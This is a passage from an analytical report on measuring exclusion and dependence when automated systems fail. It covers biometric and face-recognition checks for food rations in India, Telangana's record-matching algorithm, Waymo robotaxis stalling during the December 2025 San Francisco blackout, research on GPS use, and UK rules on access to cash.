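if the districts outside the experiment got their machines early, and 1.2 million if they got them late. The total therefore depends partly on an assumption about places that the interviewers did not visit. It also counts people rather than time, so somebody who missed one month's grain counts the same as somebody who missed four.

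Households also signed by fingerprint for more grain than they told interviewers they had received. They had a reason to do this under reconciliation, because the dealer's next delivery depended on the amount they signed for. A successful check in the records therefore does not prove that a household received its full ration.

### The dispute over Jharkhand

Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell but that entitled households were substantially harmed, mostly by the way the state managed the change. Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi, economists who have long studied food rations, had earlier used a survey of 890 households in a study with a colleague, which found that the fingerprint checks brought "pain without gain". In a 2020 response on the website Ideas for India, the three argued that the new study confirmed this finding but that its public summaries obscured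 it.

They argued that fingerprints addressed a problem that hardly existed, since ghost cardholders were rare. A common fraud was for dealers to give people less than they were owed, which fingerprints cannot detect. They also doubted that reconciliation had reduced corruption in any useful sense. In their view, the state had briefly recovered grain that dealers had already stolen, and had taken about half of it from cardholders. In the areas with older machines, 49% of the cut in supplies over the full four months came out of people's rations. The state then suspended the policy amid complaints from dealers and customers.

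Muralidharan and colleagues replied in Ideas for India with *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They agreed that the fingerprint checks alone had achieved nothing, but defended the finding on reconciliation. Supplies and leakage had fallen abruptly in July, but only for the reconciled goods, and the falls were larger where dealers had had machines for longer. Before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas had also expected the bribe for a new shop licence to be 72% lower, which suggests that they expected to be able to steal less. Muralidharan and colleagues preferred the first-month figures to the four-month ones because the state had followed its rules most closely at the start.

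They also used the random differences in recorded stock to estimate that, if every dealer had started with zero recorded stock, leakage would have fallen by 77% with no loss to households. The critics called this estimate very speculative.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020), in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, replied that the others had misread their main concern. They said they wanted evidence of a sustained fall in leakage, not necessarily from a randomised trial, and that a policy that had collapsed within months could not provide it. They added that the preferred reading may depend on whether one advises the government or the people who rely on the rations.

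Leakage very probably fell in July 2017, because no other explanation fits the pattern across goods and areas, but nobody has shown that it would have stayed down. The state brought reconciliation back in August 2018, after the study's data end, and the clean-slate estimate is for a policy that Jharkhand did not try. Neither side disputes that entitled people lost food.

An earlier reform in the state of Andhra Pradesh suggests that biometric checks need not have this effect. Officials there could manually pay wages and pensions to people who could not verify their identity, and after two years fewer than half of payments went through the biometric check. Leakage fell and the savings reached the recipients. Drèze and colleagues credit the simpler smartcards used there, while Muralidharan and colleagues credit the manual option and a government that put recipients' experience ahead of savings.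 All of these were present, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Jharkhand also deleted cards outright, and the government counted them as fake. According to The Wire, the economists found that 26 of the 213 deleted cards in their sample were fake. The other 88% belonged to real households, though some may no longer have qualified. For India as a whole, the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told Parliament that it held no data on ration cards cancelled because of electronic identity checks.

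### Matching records in Telangana

A fingerprint can show who someone is but not whether they are poor enough to qualify. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) point out in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* that checking identity improves an eligibility test only by making it easier to link a person's records. The southern state of Telangana built a system called Samagra Vedika to link records that have no number in common. It started in 2016 as a police tool for profiling people of interest, and by 2018 most of the state's welfare schemes used it. It draws on as many as 30 government databases.

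The underlying technique is "entity resolution", which Amnesty International describes in three steps. The software first cleans the records and groups those that might belong together, to avoid comparing every pair. It then scores how similar two records are, using details such as name, address, date of birth and father's name, and a machine-learning model uses this to predict whether they refer to the same person. Finally, the software combines matching records into one profile. Exact matching would not work because one office may write "Murali" and another "Muralee".

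The AI in this system matches records to people. The system then applies simple eligibility rules, such as one that denies a food card to any family with a four-wheeled vehicle. If the AI matches a record to the wrong person, the system can wrongly refuse a family a card even when it applies the rules correctly.

Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes how Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, was denied rations. The algorithm, Samagra Vedika, had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. She traced the car's registration number to its real owner, and officials accepted that the match was wrong. They then refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which the investigation found to be untrue.

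The operator has to choose how similar two records must be to count as a match. Suppose the software scores pairs from 0 to 1 and gives the two Syeds 0.85. With a cutoff of 0.8, it wrongly lists the rickshaw puller as a car owner. A cutoff of 0.9 avoids that error, but it also misses a real car owner whose two records score 0.85 because a clerk misspelt his name. With the same model and data, moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Amnesty International argues that a state which buys such a system to save money has an incentive to set the cutoff low, since every match that disqualifies somebody counts as a saving.

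Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, without notice. These figures are not a count of the algorithm's errors, because they start two years before the food programme began using Samagra Vedika, and some of the cancelled cards must have belonged to people who had died, moved or stopped qualifying.

The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in court. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), two judges of the Supreme Court of India directed the state to verify in the field all the ration cards (about 1.9 million by Masood's count) it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. They also told the state's chief secretary to explain what field checks, if any, preceded the cancellations. Chowdhury (2022), in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*, quotes the bench reminding the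 state that this was "not a luxury litigation". The order does not mention an algorithm, but Deccan Herald reports that Masood's lawyer blamed one at the hearing, and that the judges had heard of 17 parameters behind the decisions.

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for review and processed 205,734, approving 15,471 (7.5%). Pulitzer Center concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, but the figure applies only to the applications processed. If the remaining applicants succeeded at the same rate, about 37,000 in total would get their cards back. About 1.4 million cancelled cards did not come up for review. Their holders may have known that they no longer qualified, or may never have heard that they could apply. The reviewers also worked for the government that had made the original decisions, and Bee's second refusal shows that a review can fail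 too.

Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of the state's IT department, defended the system, saying that in-person checks had been opaque and had led to corruption, and that several departments had found very high accuracy in their own tests. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), he said its efficiency at filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84% to as much as 95%. That figure measures how many spurious applications the system catches, not how many valid ones it rejects. Outsiders cannot easily find out how many valid applications are rejected. The state refused to release the source code because a private company had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year designing an audit that would have fed invented records to the company's general-purpose software, but gave up because access cost too much.

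### Face recognition for mothers and small children

India also distributes food through some 1.4 million anganwadis, local centres that combine nursery education with nutrition and health services. Pregnant women, nursing mothers and the youngest children get a take-home ration. Since July 2025 the central government has required a face check before a worker hands over the ration.

The first identity check is ordinary automation. The worker enters the woman's Aadhaar details in the Poshan Tracker app, and a one-time password goes to the mobile phone linked to her Aadhaar number. For the second check, which uses AI, the woman looks into the worker's phone and blinks when told to, and the app compares her face with the photograph on her Aadhaar record. If they match, the worker hands over the food. If not, they try again in better light or without a headscarf. One worker told the journalist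 Hera Rizwan that these checks take over four hours a day in the weeks when she has to do them.

Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, reports that the app contains Google's ML Kit. Google replied that ML Kit can detect a face but not identify whose it is, so another component presumably does the matching. The responsible ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the system on pregnant women, whose faces often change during pregnancy.

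The government says the programme used to have no way to verify recipients. The Press Information Bureau's official account, *Poshan Tracker* (2026), says that Aadhaar checks prevent leakage and remove ghost entries, and that the app replaced 11 paper registers. Madhukalya's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* reports the ministry's claim that faces are hard to forge. These aims are reasonable, but the government has published no estimate of how much fraud the face checks have stopped. Identity checks can also miss obvious cases. The New Indian Express's *2.4K 'dead' workers use Aadhaar to get PDS benefits in Odisha* (2026) reports that an audit of Odisha's grain programme found 2,487 cases of rations drawn in the names of dead people.

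The published figures on enrolment and delivery come from three different counts:

| Date | Group counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 47.3 million people eligible for take-home rations | 27.9 million had received them through face recognition |
| May 2026 | 89.3 million people registered in the app | Over 55 million received supplementary food on at least 15 days, and 51.7 million on at least 21 |
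| June 2026 | 43.7 million people eligible for take-home rations | 97.87% had passed the identity and face match |

Rizwan describes nearly half of those eligible in December as locked out. The ministry reported that 52.68% were served, although its own counts give 59%. The remainder can't be treated as the number of people refused, because some may have got food without a scan and many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months. The May figures cover cooked meals as well as take-home rations, and not everyone in the app is entitled to food.

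South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 932,322 eligible people remained unmatched in June 2026. Matching rates ranged from 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh to 99.94% in Karnataka. Two members of Parliament asked how many people had had food delayed or refused because of the checks. The ministry gave no figures for delays or refusals. It cited the 97.87% matching rate and listed safeguards: workers can match faces offline, a woman who cannot come can nominate somebody else, and a helpline takes complaints. It also said that nobody has to complete the password and Aadhaar face match more than once.

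The safeguards can fail. A woman in Bihar whom Rizwan calls Preeti was nine months pregnant and anaemic, and had gone four months without rations because her face no longer matched a photograph from before her marriage. She went to the block office twice to update it, and both times staff told her that the server was down. Another woman could not receive the password because her husband, who was on a building site in Delhi, had the phone linked to her Aadhaar number. In February 2026 an update let pregnant women and nursing mothers use other identity documents with a supervisor's approval, but Rizwan reports that these women still need a face scan.

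### Why 98% matched does not mean 2% refused

The ministry reports the share of people on the list who have passed a match, whereas the exclusion rate is the share of entitled people who get no food. Three invented districts, each with 1,000 entitled women, show how much the two can differ.

In the first district, 980 women pass the match and the worker serves the other 20 using a paper register. In the second, 980 also pass, but the other 20 get no rations, and neither do the 49 matched women (5%) whose scan fails on collection day. In the third, only 900 pass. Supervisors tell workers to delete 80 of the 100 who failed, and all 100 get no rations.

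| | First district | Second district | Third district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled women | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Women still on the list | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |
| Matched | 980 | 980 | 900 |
| Published match rate | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Women who get no food | 0 | 69 | 100 |
| Exclusion rate | 0% | 6.9% | 10% |

The third district has some basis in fact. Anganwadi workers told Rizwan that supervisors pressed them to show 100% completion and to remove women who repeatedly failed the check. One centre had removed eight women. Each removal raises the match rate because it takes a failure out of the denominator. The number of people eligible for take-home rations fell by 3.6 million between the December and June counts. This fall isn't evidence of mass removals, since children grow out of the programme and the two counts may define eligibility differently. A published count of deletions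 and the reasons for them would show whether mass removals took place.

Enrolment can rise while food delivery falls. Kesharwani's *Anganwadis* found this pattern in data from Madhya Pradesh, where coverage of supplementary food was falling even though Aadhaar verification had reached 99.93%.

### What a monitor would need to record

The first measure is how often people entitled to rations are refused them. A monitor would draw a random sample from the beneficiary list, add people deleted from it during the past year, and ask each person what they received and why they missed anything. The reasons matter because an empty storeroom and a failed scan need different remedies. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest regular calls to a sample of beneficiaries, but calls alone would miss women whose husbands have the phone, so some interviews would have to be in person. The raw rate would still include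 people who would have missed rations without the check. In Jharkhand, 15% of households got nothing in a given month even without the machines, so a control group was needed to measure how much the machines added.

The length of each gap matters as much as the number of people affected. If 100 women each miss one month's ration, the total is the same as if 25 women each miss four, but four months is nearly half a pregnancy. The government already counts the people who receive food on at least 15 and at least 21 days a month. It could publish these counts separately for people who have failed a match, along with the longest gaps.

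An average that counts only settled appeals can understate how long people wait. Suppose five people appeal, three get an answer after one, two and three months, and two are still waiting after seven years. The average for the settled cases is two months. Bee would be one of the two still waiting. She lost her card in 2016, officials took four years to reject her renewal, and in January 2024 she still had no ration. A fair measure would count from the day the food stops and include open cases. It would also record how many people never appeal, such as Preeti, who did not know that the helpline existed.

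Lastly, a monitor would record how often people who fail the check get their food another way on the same day. Some laws require providers to keep an alternative available, as British law does for cash, but an official fallback may be of little use in practice. Jharkhand offered one-time passwords, but few beneficiaries had a working phone linked to their Aadhaar number. Telangana's officials could overrule the algorithm if they gave reasons, but they often accepted its decision. Heavy use of a fallback can mean that the check works badly or that staff are free to help, so the figure can be interpreted only alongside the refusal rate.

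Some of this help goes unrecorded. Shyamla Devi, an anganwadi worker in Jharkhand, had to take at least four children off her list after their mothers failed the face match. The children still come every morning, and she feeds them from whatever the centre has.

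## Mobility: driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. That evening Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped carrying passengers there. An outage like this is a natural test of dependence, because for some hours everyone who relied on the service has to travel another way or stay where they are. Researchers can then study what people did without the service instead of asking what they would do.

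### Why the cars stopped

Waymo's software drives the car with nobody at the wheel. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also sends a request to a human remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

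Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a backlog can build. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and staff can answer only $\mu$, the number of cars waiting after $t$ minutes is

$$Q = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get 15, so there is no lasting queue. If a blackout raises requests to 25 a minute, then after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. In March 2026, Waymo actually had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That ratio can work when cars run into problems at different times, but a blackout causes the same problem for hundreds of them at once.

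*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), filed two weeks after Waymo's, gives the city's account. The table combines the two filings.

| Time on 20 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 2:18 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
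| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of Waymo cars causing trouble |

The outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at its peak, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). By Sunday morning, 21,000 were still without power. Waymo's cars returned to the roads that afternoon, except in areas that were still dark (Mission Local, 2025).

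Waymo told the Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first few hours. But the first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets, and the city's worst two hours came afterwards.

The company now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes address the cause of the December backlog, but they would not necessarily help in a different emergency. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should demand proof that the cars could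 handle an earthquake. In July 2026, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked California for statewide standards on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

### Counting cars and counting people

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

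Robotaxis stalled more than 1,500 times during the blackout, and the average car in the area stalled about twice. KQED and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe this figure as the number of robotaxis that stalled. The whole city had only about 1,000 Waymo robotaxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Even the correct figure is hard to interpret. Waymo points out that it includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that only an expert review could show whether a given car needed help. The company also gave no figure for an ordinary Saturday. The city's own count was much smaller, but the city did provide a baseline. There were 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymos blocking public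 transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The SFMTA believes its records miss many more cases, because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

Nobody has published how long the cars stood still. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, together they came to at least

$$1{,}593 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 3{,}186 \text{ minutes} \approx 53 \text{ hours}$$

of vehicle time. If the average stop lasted ten minutes, the total would be about 266 hours. The Commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, and Waymo's answer gave no durations. Its representatives also declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

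The Commission also asked whether the stopped cars had passengers and how they got out. Waymo replied by describing its general procedures. The car's screen and the app give instructions, and support staff contact riders when the software detects an interrupted trip. Under these procedures, riders should stay seated with their belts on, but may leave if they judge it best. The filing doesn't give the number of passengers in stopped cars on 20 December, so it's unclear how much of the 53 hours involved cars with people in them.

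Mijares Torres tells the story of one of those people, Michele Riva, a 30-year-old engineer. His car stopped in front of a busy intersection about a minute from his destination. He waited, spent around three minutes trying to reach customer support, then gave up and walked the last couple of blocks. The next day he tried to order another Waymo before he saw the notice that the service was paused. He thought the car had been right to be cautious and called Waymo "truly a good service".

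Riva lost a few minutes because he was almost home and could walk. The same stop could have been much more serious for a wheelchair user, or for a blind person in the middle of an unfamiliar dark junction. These cases would look the same in stop records alone. The city has asked for the number, duration and location of stoppages. That data would help it plan for emergencies, but it wouldn't cover the effects on passengers.

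City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. From July 2026, a California law required companies to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. The Commission was considering whether to set a standard for how quickly passengers can reach support, or at least make companies report how long it takes. Waymo opposed both, saying there was no indication that customers had generally faced unreasonably long waits.

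### What an outage can measure

A blackout is a poor test of dependence on one company, because it also disrupts the alternatives. Hoodline (2025) reports that BART, the regional railway, closed or bypassed stations including Powell Street and Civic Center, and that the city's Muni network changed its underground and bus services. Officials advised people to stay home. Someone who cancelled a trip that evening may have done so because they could not get a robotaxi, could not get a train, or did not want to go out.

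Comparing robotaxi users with their neighbours would remove some of this effect. Let $L$ be the share of planned trips that people abandon:

$$\text{excess loss} = (L^{\text{users}}_{\text{outage}} - L^{\text{users}}_{\text{normal}}) - (L^{\text{others}}_{\text{outage}} - L^{\text{others}}_{\text{normal}})$$

Suppose robotaxi users abandoned 30% of their planned trips during the blackout and normally abandon 5%, while their neighbours abandoned 22% and normally abandon 4%. The excess loss is $25 - 18 = 7$ percentage points. The blackout in general would then account for most of the lost trips. The comparison is imperfect, because people who use robotaxis may be less likely to own a car.

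Later interruptions offer different tests. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later it paused again ahead of storms and exceptionally high tides, but announced the pause the day before, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Riders had time to make other plans, so comparing the announced pause with the December 2025 blackout could show how much the harm depends on warning. However, bad weather also keeps people at home, which complicates the comparison. California's temporary ban on Waymo using freeways, also in November 2026, might be a cleaner test because it affected riders whose usual trips use a freeway, left other riders' trips largely unchanged, and involved no power cut.

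Any of these tests would need records about people:

| What to record | Why vehicle data is not enough |
|---|---|
| Trips interrupted, refused or never requested | A person who sees the notice and closes the app produces no stoppage |
| Delay in reaching the destination | A car may stand for an hour after its passenger has walked home in five minutes |
| The alternative used, and its cost | A free lift and a $90 taxi both get someone home |
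| Disability, and access to a car | An average can hide the few people who had no way to travel |
| What the person missed | A late dinner and a missed dialysis appointment may involve the same delay |

The company has some of the data for the first row, but the rest requires a survey. Researchers could sample people who had used the service in the affected area during the previous month and ask them within a few days about the trips they had planned. Surveying only people who requested a ride that evening would miss those who had planned a trip but never made a request, just as India's ration machines miss people who don't come to the shop.

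A short outage is also an imperfect measure of dependence. It can exaggerate dependence because people have no time to arrange other transport, or understate it because most errands can wait until morning. If a company left a city for good, people would have months to adapt, but they would have to replace every trip.

### Two riders with the same usage

Farid and Greta are two invented riders who each make 25 trips a month, 20 of them by robotaxi. Farid lives on a bus route and took the bus for most of his trips until robotaxis arrived. Greta is blind, lives far from a bus stop and used to depend on rides from friends.

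| | Farid | Greta |
|---|---|---|
| Trips a month before robotaxis | 25 | 8 |
| Trips a month now | 25 | 25 |
| Trips by robotaxi | 20 | 20 |
| Delay if only robotaxis stop | 10 minutes (bus) | 40 minutes (taxi with a driver) |
| Delay in a blackout | 45 minutes (walks) | 3 hours (waits for a friend) |

The company's records show two identical customers. An outage would reveal Greta's greater dependence only if someone recorded how each of them got home.

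Greta has also gained far more from robotaxis, which have given her 17 extra trips a month, while Farid just takes them instead of the bus. If the service closed for good, Farid would go back to the bus. Greta might not get back to her original eight trips, because the friends who used to drive her may have moved away or got used to not being asked.

### New journeys for people who cannot drive

Driverless cars can let people who cannot drive travel alone. In Phoenix, Arizona, Waymo already carries riders aged 14 to 17 with a parent's permission. California did not allow unaccompanied minors in driverless taxis when Waymo filed its comments in January 2026. The company asked the Commission to lift the ban and to make this its first decision, citing strong public interest.

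A 15-year-old in Phoenix can therefore get to a friend's house or an after-school job without asking a parent to drive. Waymo notes that minors can already use public transport and, above a minimum age, ride-hailing services with human drivers. A robotaxi may mostly add convenience for a teenager near a good bus route, but it may be the only way for one in a distant suburb to get to work.

The case may be stronger for disabled people, since many cannot drive at any age, but the filing contains little evidence about how they use the service. When asked what accessibility requirements should apply to customer support, Waymo said it had invested significantly in accessibility tools and would support further study. It did not report how many disabled people use its cars or whether they travel more as a result. The company provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California, but that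 total does not distinguish Farid's 20 trips from Greta's 20. To measure the gain, researchers would have to ask riders about all their travel, by any means, before and after the service arrived.

### Finding the way without directions

The December blackout also knocked out mobile networks, Axios reports. Someone who left a stalled car far from home might have had to find her way without a map on her phone. Her options then depended partly on her navigation skills and how well she knew the city. Researchers have studied whether satellite navigation weakens either of these. The devices they studied use simpler automation to locate the user and give directions.

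In an influential early study, *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use of 50 young drivers in Montreal, then tested them in two virtual mazes. In one maze, participants learned which path in each pair led to a hidden object. Some remembered where the object lay relative to landmarks such as mountains, and others memorised whether to turn left or right at a given point. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that the memorised turns no longer worked but knowledge of the landmarks still did.

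People with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first of these trials ($r = -0.22$). In the other maze, they drew poorer maps ($r = -0.22$) and noticed fewer landmarks ($r = -0.26$). These correlations each account for about 5–7% of the differences between people. Five of the 11 measures were significantly related to lifetime GPS use. GPS users learned the mazes as quickly as others.

About three years later, 13 of the drivers returned. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in map drawing ($r = -0.52$) and on one of the landmark trials ($r = -0.68$, with a 95% interval from $-0.91$ to $-0.10$). Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS use probably caused the decline, because heavier users had not initially rated their own sense of direction any lower. But in the same sample, people who rated themselves higher did slightly worse on the landmark trials,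 and the ratings had no significant relation to performance in the other maze. The ratings were a poor measure of ability, so people with weaker spatial memory may still have used GPS more.

A broader review, *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), had more mixed results. It covered 23 studies, with 13 to 636 participants each, and combined the results of 18.

| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95% interval |
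|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Finding and following a route | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The last result is the most relevant to getting home, but its interval is so wide that GPS use could be associated with either better or worse performance. Miola and colleagues rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

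The results also varied by type of study. All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew their surroundings less well. Of the six experiments that gave people a device, two found that it improved this knowledge, two found that it reduced it, and two found no difference. The negative average may therefore partly reflect who chooses to use GPS. Someone who follows directions through a new district may also learn little about it without becoming worse at finding her way elsewhere. Poor local knowledge or weaker navigation skills could each leave her lost in a blackout, but she might fix the lack of local knowledge by studying a paper map for an afternoon.

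Total hours of use may be too crude a measure, because people use GPS in different ways. One person checks the route before leaving and then puts the phone away, while another follows every instruction on a daily commute. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is very little research on how people use navigation aids.

A removal test could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign regular users to keep their navigation app or go without it for three months, then ask both groups to cross a familiar and an unfamiliar district unaided. A second test, some months after everyone had the app back, would show whether any difference lasted. Similar tests exist for doctors and programmers who use AI at work. The results might not apply to everyone, since Miola and colleagues left out studies of people with "pathological or atypical conditions".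 Someone like Greta may need spoken directions to walk an unfamiliar route.

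## A legally monitored alternative: access to cash in the United Kingdom

When Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco, nobody had a record of how else their passengers could get home. The British government keeps a similar record for payments. Most people in the United Kingdom now pay by card or phone, and the law makes a regulator responsible for ensuring that they can still get cash near home. Although this case doesn't involve AI, it is an example of a state measuring whether an alternative to a digital service still exists.

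The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 requires the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, to seek to ensure "reasonable provision" of services for withdrawing and depositing cash. The Act covers deposits because a shop that cannot easily bank its takings may stop accepting cash.

HM Treasury's *Cash Access Policy Statement* (2023) sets out what the government considers reasonable access. At least 95% of people in urban areas should live within 1 mile of a place to withdraw and deposit cash, and at least 95% of people in rural areas within 3 miles. For personal accounts, only free services count. The government based these distances on the coverage that existed in 2022, which it wanted to maintain, and not on how far a person can reasonably travel. During the FCA's consultation, one respondent suggested 800 metres for towns, because a mile is a long way for someone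 who has trouble walking.

### How the rules find a gap

National coverage can stay high while one town loses its last bank. The FCA's *Access to Cash* (2024) therefore contains rules for local gaps. The rules took effect in September 2024 and apply to 14 large banks and building societies. LINK, which runs the country's cash machine network, can assess those gaps for them.

An assessment starts when a cash facility closes or substantially cuts its services for at least six months, or when someone in the community asks for one. The assessor draws a boundary around the people and businesses who could be affected, and then checks three things:

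- whether at least 95% of people there live within the relevant distance of the service;
- whether the remaining facilities have the capacity to serve them;
- whether the actual time and cost of the journey are reasonable.

Failing any one of these counts as a deficiency, and the assessor examines how badly it affects the area. If the impact is significant, the banks must fill the gap, normally within three months, and a bank cannot close the old facility until the required service is running. They must keep the new service for at least two years, and can end it after that only if a new assessment allows it.

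The third check accounts for some of the problems that distance alone misses. A journey may be unreasonable if it takes much longer or costs much more than a trip to the nearest shopping centre. The FCA gives the example of a bus or ferry that runs once a week. It also mentions people in Northern Ireland whose closest town is across the border, where the cash machines dispense euros.

By July 2026 LINK had completed over 1,500 assessments, and about 275 of them (roughly 18%) had led to new services, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from FCA on Access to Cash regime* (2026). Many of these services are banking hubs, shared branches where customers of different banks can use a counter. The 18% figure is hard to interpret because it could mean that most closures leave enough cash services nearby, or that the test sets too low a standard for adequate access.

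### What the coverage figures measure

To calculate national coverage, the FCA maps home addresses and cash access points and measures the straight-line distance between them. It published its latest figures, which cover the second half of 2025, in July 2026 (Financial Institutions News, *FCA publishes latest access to cash figures*, 2026). The table compares them with the FCA's baseline from spring 2024, before the rules took effect.

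| Share of people within the set distance | April–June 2024 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits, urban (1 mile) | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Deposits, rural (3 miles) | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Withdrawals, urban (1 mile) | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Withdrawals, rural (3 miles) | 98.5% | 98.1% |

All four figures meet the standard, but a small percentage of a country is a lot of people. With 54.3 million people in urban areas and 12.7 million in rural ones, the number living too far from a free place to deposit cash is

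$$0.028 \times 54.3 + 0.027 \times 12.7 \approx 1.9 \text{ million}$$

The standard would allow about 3.4 million people to be without nearby access, so another 1.5 million could lose it without a breach. The national average also doesn't show regional differences. In rural Northern Ireland, only 94.8% of people live within 3 miles of a place to deposit cash, and only about half live within 1 mile.

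The measure accounts for price by excluding the 9,126 machines that charge a fee from its headline figures, which also leave out cashback from shops. It does not account for opening hours. About 15% of the 14,409 places that count towards deposit coverage are mobile bank stops or mobile and part-time post offices, which typically open for a few hours or on certain days. A village that a van visits on Tuesday mornings therefore scores the same as one with a post office open six days a week.

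The FCA publishes some of the missing details separately. Among the large banks' branches that reported on temporary closures, 8.3% had closed for at least a day. At least 92% of these branches have wheelchair access, but the FCA has no equivalent information for post offices, which make up three-quarters of the places counted as offering cash deposits. A wheelchair user could therefore be counted as covered because they live within a mile of a counter they cannot reach.

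It is not yet known whether the rules have worked. In December 2025 the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would begin a review in late 2026 and publish it in spring 2027. It planned to assess whether access was better than it would have been without the rules. That is hard to establish because the rules started everywhere at once, which left no comparison group. Rural deposit coverage has fallen by 0.7 percentage points since the baseline, but it might have fallen further without the rules. In July 2026 the FCA paused the review to avoid duplicating Richard Lloyd's wider inquiry into banking.

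Lloyd's report, the Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services* (November 2026), estimates that more than three million adults regularly rely on in-person banking and finds that existing services do not fully meet their needs. Cash coverage had barely changed while bank branches closed. The share of people living within three miles of a large bank's branch fell from 87% in 2022 to 79.6% in 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026). A post office counter can replace a branch for someone paying in £200, but may not help a widow who has to sort out her husband's accounts. The government has promised to legislate for in-person banking too, but has not yet decided what "reasonable access" will mean.

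### Whether shops take the cash

A cash machine is of little use if the shops near it accept only cards. British law generally lets businesses choose which payments to accept. The FCA has no power over that choice and collects no data on it.

Surveys of cash acceptance seem to contradict each other. In its response to the Treasury Committee's *Acceptance of cash* (2025), the government cited a retail trade body whose surveyed members all took cash in their physical stores, and another that put acceptance among convenience stores at 99%. But LINK's *Keeping Choice Alive*, a survey of 1,116 small and medium-sized high-street businesses in September 2025, found that only 77% accepted cash. In an earlier LINK survey, half of consumers said they had recently been somewhere that refused or discouraged cash.

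Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts. Large chains and convenience stores take cash more often than small cafés and salons do. The consumer figure also rises with the number of places people visit. If 95% of places accept cash and someone visits 14 of them at random, the chance of at least one refusal is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

So half of consumers can meet a refusal even when nearly every business takes cash.

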